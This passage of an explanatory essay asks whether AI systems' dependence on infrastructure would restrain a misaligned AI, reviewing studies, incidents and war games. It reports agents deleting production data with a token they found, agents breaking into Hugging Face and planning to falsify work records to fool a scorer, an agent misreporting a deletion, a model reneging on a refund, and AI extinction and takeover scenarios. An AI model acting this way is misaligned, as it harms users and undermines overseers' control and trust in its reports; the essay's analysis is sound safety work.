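The experiment only recorded answers to questions, and a model could talk about disconnection differently each time yet always take the same steps to avoid it. But anyone who expects dependence on infrastructure to restrain current models is assuming that they have a stable wish to keep operating, or a stable goal that requires it, and the experiment found no sign of either. This also counts against the fear that these models are hiding a fixed plan to survive at people's expense.

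### Preferences that become more orderly

*Utility Engineering*, the 2025 paper by Mazeika and colleagues that found orderly discounting in GPT-4o, points the other way. The researchers repeatedly made models choose between two outcomes, then tried to assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the numbers would predict the choices. This works only if the choices are reasonably consistent. For example, no set of numbers can describe a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

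Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more definite preferences, and that these were less often circular, as when a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models also valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results, weighted by probability, as a rational chooser would. They describe these patterns as value systems that emerge with scale, and report cases in which a model valued AI systems above some people.

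A forced choice makes a model answer even when it has no view, so some of the consistency could come from the method. The inconsistent choices between money and delay described earlier are another reason for caution.

Even if the result is sound, it does not contradict Hägele and colleagues, who found that scatter grew with the length of the reasoning. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked for a short choice between two descriptions. They also combined many answers to each question, and the averages can be orderly even when individual answers are not. A model that preferred waiting to attacking in 999 of 1,000 trials would look extremely consistent on a utility scale, but the remaining trial would still be a problem for the dependence argument.

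Orderly preferences are also limited evidence here because the model answers each question with no memory of the last one. Its choices fit together across many separate questions, which is some evidence of a stable character. This does not show that an agent would keep the same goal through months of work in which it took notes, met obstacles and received new instructions.

### Longer tasks

A reader of RobertM's post asked how anyone could believe that models were becoming less coherent while the industry competed to complete ever longer tasks. METR measures the length of task a model can complete by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update, put the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus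 4.5. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, but the rise is still very steep.

Both findings can be true, because a time horizon measures how often models succeed, while error-incoherence describes their failures. Suppose an older model fails every ten-hour task in the same way, while a newer one completes half of them and fails the rest in ten different ways. The newer model is far more capable but also more error-incoherent. RobertM's critics and supporters would probably agree that, for most purposes, it is better at holding on to a goal.

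In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more, but warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Sixteen hours is two working days, and a working month is about 160 hours, or 3.3 doublings more. At 89 days per doubling, reaching 160 hours would take about ten months, but METR would need longer tasks to find out whether the trend held.

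The 50% success standard is also far too low for a restraint. If a model's failures arrived at a constant rate, a 50% chance of getting through 16 hours without one would mean about a 0.1% chance (0.5¹⁰) of getting through 160. That estimate is too pessimistic, because agents can notice and repair many of their mistakes, and failing at a difficult task is very different from attacking the people who run the grid. Still, a horizon measures how much a model can do, and judging this risk requires knowing how often it does something ruinous.

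### A year of running a vending machine

Some simulations cover longer periods. Backlund and Petersson of the company Andon Labs designed *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which a model runs a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and refill the machine. Each task is simple, but a single run can involve more than 20 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

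In the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that fell apart. Models misread delivery schedules, lost track of orders, or went into long, irrelevant loops from which they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated stock as delivered when it had not arrived. It then declared the business closed, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. The breakdowns did not coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a larger memory would probably not have prevented them.

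Critics of the dependence argument fear a larger version of this failure. The model had one clear goal and nobody opposing it, yet it ruined its own business because of a false belief about its supplies. The failure was hard to predict from the model's average results, since it usually did well.

Later models have done much better. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished a simulated year on a revised version of the test with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. Its lapses were also different. Andon Labs described it promising a customer a refund and then deciding not to pay, to save the money. This is closer to bias than to variance, because the model was consistently pursuing profit at someone else's expense. A few anecdotes from one simulation cannot settle the question, but here the more capable models seem to have broken down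 less often and engaged in more calculated misconduct, the opposite of what Hägele and colleagues forecast.

A simulated year is still an easy test of whether an AI keeps its goals, because the model's goal is written in instructions it can reread at any time. A misaligned AI waiting for years would have to keep a goal that its developers never gave it, without written instructions, through retraining and replacement by newer versions.

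## Have AI agents already damaged systems they rely on?

The vending machine and the energy reserve were simulations. Companies now also let AI agents work on real databases and servers, and some of those agents have destroyed things. It is tempting to read the news reports as early examples of an AI wrecking its own supports. Three tests help to check whether a case really is one:

- Did the agent depend on what it damaged?
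- Could it have foreseen the damage?
- Did it have a stake in the outcome, meaning a goal of its own that the damage set back?

An incident shows that dependence failed to restrain an AI agent only if the agent needed what it damaged, could have foreseen the damage, and had something to lose from it. An agent that deletes something it never needed has been careless, but the dependence argument gave it no reason to hold back.

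The test about stakes is the hardest to apply, because nobody can look up an agent's goals. An agent is also usually one copy of a model working on one job. If it ruins the job, that copy stops, but the model keeps running for other users.

### An outage at Amazon

The Financial Times, as summarised by the AI news site The Decoder, reported that a service of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, went down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, to make certain changes, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper counted at least two outages in which Amazon's AI tools played a part.

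Amazon published a rebuttal that GeekWire, a technology news site, called "unusually pointed". It blamed a person for misconfiguring a set of permissions and argued that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon called the claim about a second outage "entirely false".

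These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon denies that AI was the cause but does not say what Kiro did, and a tool with too many permissions can delete things no matter who is to blame for the permissions. The claim that Kiro itself chose to delete the environment comes from unnamed sources.

Even if the sources are right, Kiro did not damage anything it needed. Amazon says the fault did not affect its computing, storage or AI services, and a coding tool does not need a spending report to work. The damage would have been easy to foresee, because a deleted environment cannot serve anyone until someone rebuilds it. But there is no sign that Kiro had a stake in keeping the service up.

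### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live records, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding assistant, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate area for testing, when it ran into a login credential that did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do so, it used an access token, a key that lets a program issue commands, which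 it had found in a file unrelated to its job.

The deletion took nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold the live data, and Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had a record of their bookings.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging area. It had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because a language model wrote it on request after the event, and models can give a plausible reason for a choice whether or not that reason produced it. The model that preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks got the dates wrong when it explained its choice.

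Crane blames Cursor, which advertises protections against destructive commands, but he blames Railway more. He had created the token to manage web addresses, and says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete live data without confirmation. Others blamed Crane. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that some social media users thought PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." The Daily WTF, a website about software blunders, expressed surprise that anyone would store such a token in their code. Both sides have a point, because people left a powerful token where the agent could find it, and the agent went looking for one and used it for something nobody had requested.

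Reports also differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. Crane first wrote that the newest recoverable backup was three months old and that Railway, after more than 30 hours, could not say whether it could recover more. The Indian Express' *No warning, no confirmation* repeated that the company had restored only a partial backup. But on 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes it as restored "apparently in full". Railway says it keeps separate off-site disaster backups.

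Railway's website had always allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a deletion command sent by a program took effect at once. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, presents such limits as the remedy. He is probably right for this kind of accident, because a delay works whatever the agent's reason for the deletion.

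The agent did not depend on the database, since the model behind it ran on other companies' computers and kept running after the deletion. The agent could have foreseen the damage, because Railway documents that wiping a volume deletes its backups. It spoiled the job it had been given, but that job was PocketOS's goal, and nothing suggests that the agent lost anything it wanted for itself.

By its own account, the agent assumed that two environments were separate when they shared a component, and it acted without checking. In a more dangerous setting, an AI that shut down part of a power grid could make the same mistake about which cables its own data centre uses.

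### An agent that wiped its own email

The next agent, Ash, did use what it destroyed. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to "break" a handful of AI agents. The agents ran around the clock on their own virtual machines, with email accounts, chat channels and files they could edit, including their own instructions. Ash ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

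A researcher who was not Ash's owner sent it a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash then revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, and the researcher asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, and as the researcher kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole account, which it called a "nuclear" option. The researcher approved, and Ash asked once more before going ahead with the reset.

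The reset erased the email set-up on Ash's machine, so Ash could no longer access its mail. The provider's server was unharmed, although Shapira and colleagues sometimes say that Ash destroyed its mail server. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the provider's website, where Ash's owner saw it. The next day Ash posted "Nuclear options work" on a social network for AI agents.

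Ash depended modestly on its email set-up, which it used to deal with people and which had taken a lot of human help to install. After the reset, its owner had to reinstall the set-up by hand. Ash could have foreseen the loss, and it treated the reset as drastic, calling it "nuclear" and asking for confirmation. Shapira and colleagues nevertheless think Ash failed to understand how the reset would affect the rest of the system, including its owner's use of the mail. They also point out that Ash could simply have asked the researcher to change the password.

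The test about stakes is more interesting to apply here than to the Amazon or PocketOS cases. Ash had agreed to protect the secret, and it gave up its email to do so, but this protected nothing. If protecting the secret counts as Ash's own goal, this was a miscalculation in the full sense, though a tiny one. It may not count, because Ash had the goal only because a stranger had asked, and it acted because the stranger kept pushing. Ash also lost a tool rather than anything it needed to keep running. Shapira and colleagues warn that words such as "believed" describe the agents' behaviour and imply nothing about an inner life.

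They observe that their agents could carry out smaller tasks alone but didn't understand themselves well enough to recognise reliably when a task was beyond them. This fits the experiments on overconfidence.

### Agents that knocked out their own server

The largest case began in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models can find and use security weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but many agents began to communicate, and in July some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model that the company never planned to release, though OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol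 also took part.

A week before the attack, the agents had already damaged a shared package server inside OpenAI that they used to install software. They had also turned it into an unauthorised message board. By 4 July their sustained activity had made the server unavailable. OpenAI took it offline the next day and cancelled the agents' credentials. The message board disappeared when OpenAI's security team rebuilt the server.

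This is the clearest case of dependence. Agents that needed a service broke it by using it too heavily, and people repaired it, much as in the experiments with shared reserves. A single agent probably could not have foreseen the outage, since each saw mainly its own share of the load, and OpenAI does not suggest that any agent set out to cause it.

The agents had little at stake. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board on the rebuilt server. An agent whose run had already ended lost nothing, and the research model could be run again as soon as OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July. This part of the account also relies on OpenAI's word, because the independent investigators looked almost entirely at events from 7 July on.

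### What the Hugging Face attackers wanted

The outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its three investigators, including Cotra, who wrote the definition of self-sufficiency, spent six days at OpenAI. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 found the new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

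METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already worked out the answers by other means, but expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers reached the wrong way. They aimed to learn how to fool it from traces of other test runs on Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

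The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version never checked how they had reached an answer, so they could have cheated successfully with the answers they had. OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores. Hundreds of capable agents spent days on a risky operation because of a false belief that none of them had managed to test. The error did them little harm, but it shows that many agents can share such a mistake and that talking to one another may not correct it.

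The agents did not depend on Hugging Face, except as a place to look for clues. The attack may still have defeated a goal of the research model, if that model wanted to stay in use. OpenAI afterwards quarantined its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and METR was told that even OpenAI's researchers could no longer use it.

But there is no good evidence that it wanted this. Its best-supported goal is a high score on the task at hand. OpenAI found that a related kind of cheating became more common during one of the model's training runs, and that training then reinforced it. When METR's investigators saw agents reason about falsifying the record of their work, the agents were always trying to trick the scorer, never to hide from people. That resembles Mallen's description of an AI that wants reward on the current task. Such an AI would lose nothing by being quarantined a week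 after its run ended, so the attack does not show that the model acted against its own interest.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some agents knowingly put their own tasks at risk. METR describes agents that volunteered to take down the program they were supposed to work on, so that the group could learn what happened next. If the experiment failed, the volunteer had no way to get the program back and would almost certainly fail its task. Other agents tried to recruit volunteers that had little of their working budget left. One recruiter argued that its target had no score left to lose, while the experiment might save hundreds of others. Several volunteers crashed or broke their own runs.

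This was at least partly a reasoned trade-off, though it looks like self-destruction. A volunteer that expected to fail anyway gave up little and might have helped its peers a lot. METR also reports that a number of agents seemingly crashed their virtual machines, or lost the ability to run commands, while trying new ways to tamper with the record of their work. These cases are closer to plain mistakes, because the agents needed the machines and wanted to go on working. But the experiments were new, so it is hard to say how well the agents could have judged the danger. If any documented case passes all three tests, it is probably one of these crashes, which put only the agent's own run at risk.

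One of the five conditions for dependence to restrain an AI is that it follows its own judgement, and the agents also did this inconsistently. In one example from OpenAI, an agent recognised that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and paused, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents read the same board, called the attack unethical and refused to join. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

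Here, hundreds of agents worked towards one wrong aim for days, which does not look much like the scattered accidents that Hägele and colleagues predicted from their work on the incoherence of AI errors. But the agents were not well organised either. They blocked one another's work and ignored requests to stop.

### The pause that followed

OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and disclosed its part the next day. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. That run was still on hold when OpenAI published its account on 26 August, and the company was using smaller training runs and tests to check its models' behaviour and its safeguards. It also strengthened the security of its research systems during the pause and moved staff to safety work.

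OpenAI also made it compulsory to monitor models' written reasoning in training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It calls the incident a "warning shot", but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs.

METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing beyond the redactions it notes. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is the question that matters most for the dependence argument.

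### How often do agents act safely?

These cases don't show how common such behaviour is, because people rarely write about sessions in which an agent fixed the credential and stopped instead of deleting a database. Crane lists earlier accidents involving Cursor, including one where a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands, but he does not know how many jobs went well. Ten deletions would be a rate of 1 in 1,000 if there were 10,000 comparable jobs, and one in a million if there were ten million.

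Shapira and colleagues say they did not try to estimate failure rates. They wanted to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example. Their researchers were trying to cause trouble, which should produce more failures than ordinary use. They also report unsuccessful attempts, including one in which an agent refused to help forge an email.

Unreported cases are not necessarily harmless. Ash said it had deleted an email that was still there, and a user who did not check would have counted that as a success. OpenAI's agents had been using an unauthorised message board since May, but the people who handled the server outage in July did not yet understand what it meant.

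The Hugging Face incident is unusual because METR could count the agents that did not take part. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, fewer than 4% of the agents joined the attack. But most of the others never came across the message board. Among 533 agents that had been active on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined. An average over all the agents would therefore badly understate how likely an agent is to misbehave once it is in contact with other agents and has a reason to cheat.

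A model's surroundings can also make damage less likely. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tests could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI made this measurement itself, and it covers only one kind of test. The lower rate also applies to the version that customers use, not the one that broke into Hugging Face, which was running inside the company without those protections.

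## Can an AI that misjudges so badly still cause a catastrophe?

The damage that AI agents did in 2026 was tiny compared with the destruction of human society, and optimists have a reason to expect that difference to last. Killing billions of people, or wrecking the industry that keeps them alive, takes long preparation. An AI would have to get hold of weapons or machinery, deceive the people who guard them and keep a complicated plan going for months or years. To do that, it would need an accurate understanding of governments, factories and supply chains, including the power stations and chip factories it depends on. On this view, an AI that failed to notice this dependence would also understand too little to do much harm.

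If the optimists are right, the overconfidence and short-sightedness that researchers have measured in AI systems matter much less than they seem to, because systems with these faults cannot do the worst damage.

### What would it take to kill everyone?

The best evidence for this reply comes from RAND, an American research organisation with a long history of work on nuclear strategy, which published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove the hypothesis wrong. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They examined three scenarios:

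- An AI launches all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The team thinks some people would probably survive, because humans are too numerous and spread out, and the explosions would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.
- An AI releases engineered diseases. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of diseases could probably come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.
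- An AI heats the planet. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would leave people nowhere to live. That is less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, and the gases last for hundreds or thousands of years.

The team concluded from these scenarios that an AI would fail unless it met four requirements. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without people to support it.

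Vermeer concludes that extinction by AI would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that none of the three scenarios "could happen by accident". He thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He opposes stopping AI development because people value its benefits, but he recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the strongest greenhouse gases, watching more closely for pandemics and funding AI safety research.

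### Does a miscalculating AI need to outlive its victims?

RAND's fourth requirement is close to the self-sufficiency that the dependence argument is about. Vermeer includes it because an AI would have to keep acting after society began to collapse, for example to find people who had hidden from a disease. An AI would therefore need to meet this requirement to kill everyone, but it could start without meeting it. An AI that wrongly believed it could operate without people would release the same diseases as one that really could, and its machines would then fail before it reached the last survivors.

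A disease that left 800,000 survivors scattered over the world would be a failed attack by RAND's standard. But Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, so an AI that released such a disease would destroy itself and nearly everyone else without coming close to meeting the fourth requirement.

The greenhouse scenario may not need the fourth requirement, because the gases would go on heating the planet after the AI had stopped. The AI would only have to keep its factories running until it had made enough gas. But it would still have to run a huge industrial project and hide it from international monitors, and an AI that could do that would probably understand its own supply chain fairly well, so the optimists' reply is convincing here.

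RAND's first requirement also matters less for damage short of extinction, because an AI could stop the world's chip factories without having extinction, or anything like it, as a goal. Vermeer's team deliberately ignored global catastrophe and societal collapse because it wanted to know whether anyone would be left. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the report also found that an AI could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

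### Could an AI take control without killing everyone?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, argued that RAND had asked the wrong question. It saw no reason for an advanced AI to limit itself to three methods that RAND's researchers could think of. Its main objection was that conquerors rarely kill all their opponents. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. The group said an AI that took control in this way could then kill everyone by any method, over any length of time.

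The example leaves out the German army, which had already invaded the Netherlands. An AI would need something similar to make its threat credible. One reader also defended RAND's narrow scope and doubted that taking control would make it easier to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons. The Observatory answered that a ruler can order some of the population to kill the rest.

The criticism weakens RAND's reassuring headline, but it mostly concerns an AI that takes power competently and keeps it. An erratic AI would find it harder to govern the world than to damage it. The Observatory's reading of the full report is more relevant here, because it found the report more worrying than Vermeer's summary. The report treats two of the three ways it considers that an AI could bring about nuclear war as serious risks: taking unauthorised control of the weapons, and deceiving the people who have authority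 to use them. It says that these are not extinction risks only because people would probably survive a nuclear winter. Chip factories, which the AI would depend on, are much less likely to survive one.

### Does it take less skill to break a system than to run it?

An AI that wants to replace human industry has to do every necessary job, while an AI that damages industry may need to stop only one. In the earlier example, an AI with a 90% chance of managing each of 20 necessary jobs had only about a 12% chance of managing them all. An attacker with a 10% chance of stopping each of those jobs has a chance of 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, of stopping at least one.

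Backups change this result. If three separate suppliers could do each job, an attacker with a 10% chance of stopping each supplier would have a 0.1% chance of stopping a given job and about a 2% chance of stopping at least one of the 20. So an unskilled attacker is most dangerous where few suppliers can do the same work. Electricity comes from thousands of power stations, but the most advanced chips depend on a few firms at each step, as Heninger pointed out.

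Large failures can happen without an attacker. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, gives two examples. The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada lasted 29 hours, affected about 50 million people and killed as many as 90. The Texas power failures of 2021 killed about 700. But engineers restored the power both times, and an AI that caused a similar failure would do itself no lasting harm unless it also stopped the repairs, which would take more skill or many failures at once.

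The essay also argues that AI systems will not need to break into infrastructure, because people will willingly give them control. It imagines two investment firms with equally good AI advisers. One firm checks every recommendation, while the other follows its AI without checking, trades far more often and makes much more money. If power companies face similar competitive pressure, an AI could meet RAND's second requirement, control of physical systems, without being skilled at attacking them. RAND has built a crisis exercise in which an AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies.

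### Can an AI be skilled and foolish at once?

People often have the ability to attack without the ability to foresee the consequences, though the optimists assume that the two come together. As titotal notes, Nikola Tesla, one of the great electrical engineers, denied that the electron existed. titotal also imagines copying the mind of a bricklayer who gambles, drinks and believes the earth is flat. Employers might use millions of copies to lay bricks, and every copy would keep the same false beliefs. So an AI that is useful at work may still have poor judgement.

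As titotal says, that AI would not get far with a plan to conquer the world. An AI with one dangerous skill and poor judgement elsewhere is more worrying. Developers can use a huge number of examples to train an AI to find security flaws, because a computer can check whether each attack worked. They cannot train it the same way to predict what happens to chip supplies after a continent loses power. An AI could therefore become an expert at taking over a grid's control computers and still misjudge what depends on the grid.

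However, a long attack probably takes broader abilities than a short one. An AI that must deceive people for years has to predict how they will react, a skill much closer to the foresight it would need to see the danger to itself. Uneven ability is therefore a bigger concern for quick attacks on control systems than for RAND's extinction scenarios.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

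In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of imaginary countries, a setting where a skilled player can do great damage by misreading an opponent. They tested five models that are now well out of date. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each led a nation for 14 simulated days, one per turn. The models could choose from 27 actions, from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack, and the researchers told them in the prompt that their actions would have real consequences. After each turn, another model, GPT-3.5, summarised what had happened.

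The researchers ran ten simulations for each model in each of three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. For GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, nuclear attacks made up between 0.13% and 0.21% of all actions. GPT-3.5 took so many actions in the neutral scenario that even this small share came to about 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulated fortnight. GPT-4-Base, which lacks the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear attacks about 7% of the time and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

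In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention. They then acted simultaneously, and their actions did not have to match their announced intentions. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

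Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. The table gives the rates for each model across the 14 sides it played.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
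| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers three cases. In only one did a model deliberately choose all-out war: Gemini, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. The other two, both GPT-5.2's, came from a rule that occasionally replaced a model's action with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents and unauthorised acts. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had ordered several nuclear strikes that it called "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater", and the rule turned them into all-out war. This is a plausible kind of miscalculation, in which a player takes a step it believes it can control without allowing for what could go wrong.

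Models also described dangers without acting on them. In one game Claude wrote that it might be underweighting the risks of escalation, and in the same turn it threatened a strategic strike. Payne gives a second example, in which Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real attack but still predicted only a threat. That example is weaker, because GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, which the accident rule turned into an attack.

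GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its win rate rose from 0% to 75% when there was a deadline. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them. None of the three models ever made a concession, even when losing. The most accommodating move any of them chose was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of actions.

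### Does role-play predict conduct?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that these games provide data about language models but very little about how people would act in a nuclear crisis. They are not surprised that the models escalate, because the models learned from writing on nuclear strategy that is much more about threats and resolve than about how to end a war. Rivera and colleagues had suggested the same explanation but did not test it.

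League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the escalation comes from the design of the games instead. They gave AI players two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and let them set their own aims. The players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again. Telling that side to settle the dispute on its own terms led to nuclear strikes. They ran each version only a few times. They also let players write their own moves, whereas Payne's players chose from a menu, so they cannot say which difference mattered.

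If they are right, the finding is reassuring about a model with no particular aim, but much less so about a misaligned AI, which would have its own aim. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, adds that a language model that also decides what happens after each move can push a game towards war by itself. He accepts using such games as stress tests to expose failures, but not as a basis for military plans or policy.

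The games are even weaker evidence about whether an AI would destroy the infrastructure it depends on. A model that lost a simulated country didn't lose anything it needed to run. In Payne's games a knockout nuclear strike counted as a win, so a model that launched one may simply have been playing to win. Claude's mistake of naming a risk and taking it anyway carries over best, because the rules didn't reward it for ignoring its own warning. But the evidence for that mistake is a handful of quotations from one set of games.

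### When people escalate what an AI begins

An AI might cause a catastrophe without the skill to destroy society itself, if its mistake led people to do the rest of the damage. Suppose an AI takes over the computers that control a country's power grid to get more electricity, and causes a blackout during a tense dispute with a neighbour. The government may conclude that the neighbour attacked it. Both countries already have the weapons, soldiers and plans to fight a war, so the AI's mistake could be enough to start one.

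Payne's accident rule created a similar problem. Only the player whose move had changed knew it was an accident, while its opponent saw a more aggressive act. Of the 268 nuclear-level actions whose effects Payne could follow, only 25% led the opponent to de-escalate. The opponents were language models, though, and people have had far more practice at de-escalating.

AI systems could also influence a war as advisers. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a RAND paper by Geist and Lohn (2018), describes workshops in which experts discussed an AI that advises on escalation but has no connection to nuclear launchers. Some feared that governments would adopt it before it was reliable. But an adviser that had proved reliable could also make war less likely by reducing human error. Rivera and colleagues worry that officials might come to rely on such advice and carry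 it out with little thought, which would in effect put the AI in charge. Whether human involvement limits the harm from an AI's mistakes or adds to it therefore depends largely on how much people check the AI's advice.

### Would flawed AI systems give people a warning?

In their second reply, the optimists accept that some AI systems will be foolish enough to attack. titotal argues that the most overconfident systems will attack first, fail, and alert people to the danger before a more capable AI is ready.

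titotal illustrates this with a simple model of 1,000 hostile AI systems. Each guesses how many years of preparation it needs to have a good chance of winning. The right answer is 10 years, and the guesses follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 2 years. An AI attacks when its own estimate runs out, so the lowest guess decides when the first attack comes. In titotal's simulations this was most often after about 3.8 years, more than six years too early. With 10 systems it was about 7.5 years, and with only three there was a decent chance that the first attack would come on time.

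The number of independent systems therefore matters a lot, and copies of one model might behave more like a single system because they share errors. titotal also found that the warning could come too late if technology improved quickly and early systems correctly judged how unready they were. In one version, the preparation needed fell from 100 years to 1 year over half a century, and the early systems were still waiting when later ones arrived that could win quickly.

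A gap in the argument that matters more here is that titotal's AI systems need 10 years to win, but might need much less time to cause a disaster if breaking things is easier than running them. The table below uses titotal's 1,000 systems and varies only the preparation needed for a disaster.

| Preparation needed to cause a disaster | Chance that the first attack comes too early to cause one | Average number of harmless failures beforehand |
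|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 21% | 0.2 |
| 4 years | 74% | 1.4 |
| 5 years | 99.8% | 6.2 |

The warning-shot argument depends on a wide gap between the skill needed for a harmless attempt and the skill needed for a ruinous one. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a disaster takes 5 years to prepare, people will almost certainly see several failed attacks first, starting about a year and a half before it. If it takes 3 years, the first attack will probably be a disaster.

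titotal does not claim that failed attacks would be bloodless, and points out that would-be conquerors who failed have killed a great many people. A well-meaning AI could also do it by mistake, for example by sending a sample of smallpox to the wrong laboratory. By RAND's standard, even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would be a failed attempt at extinction.

### Would people heed it?

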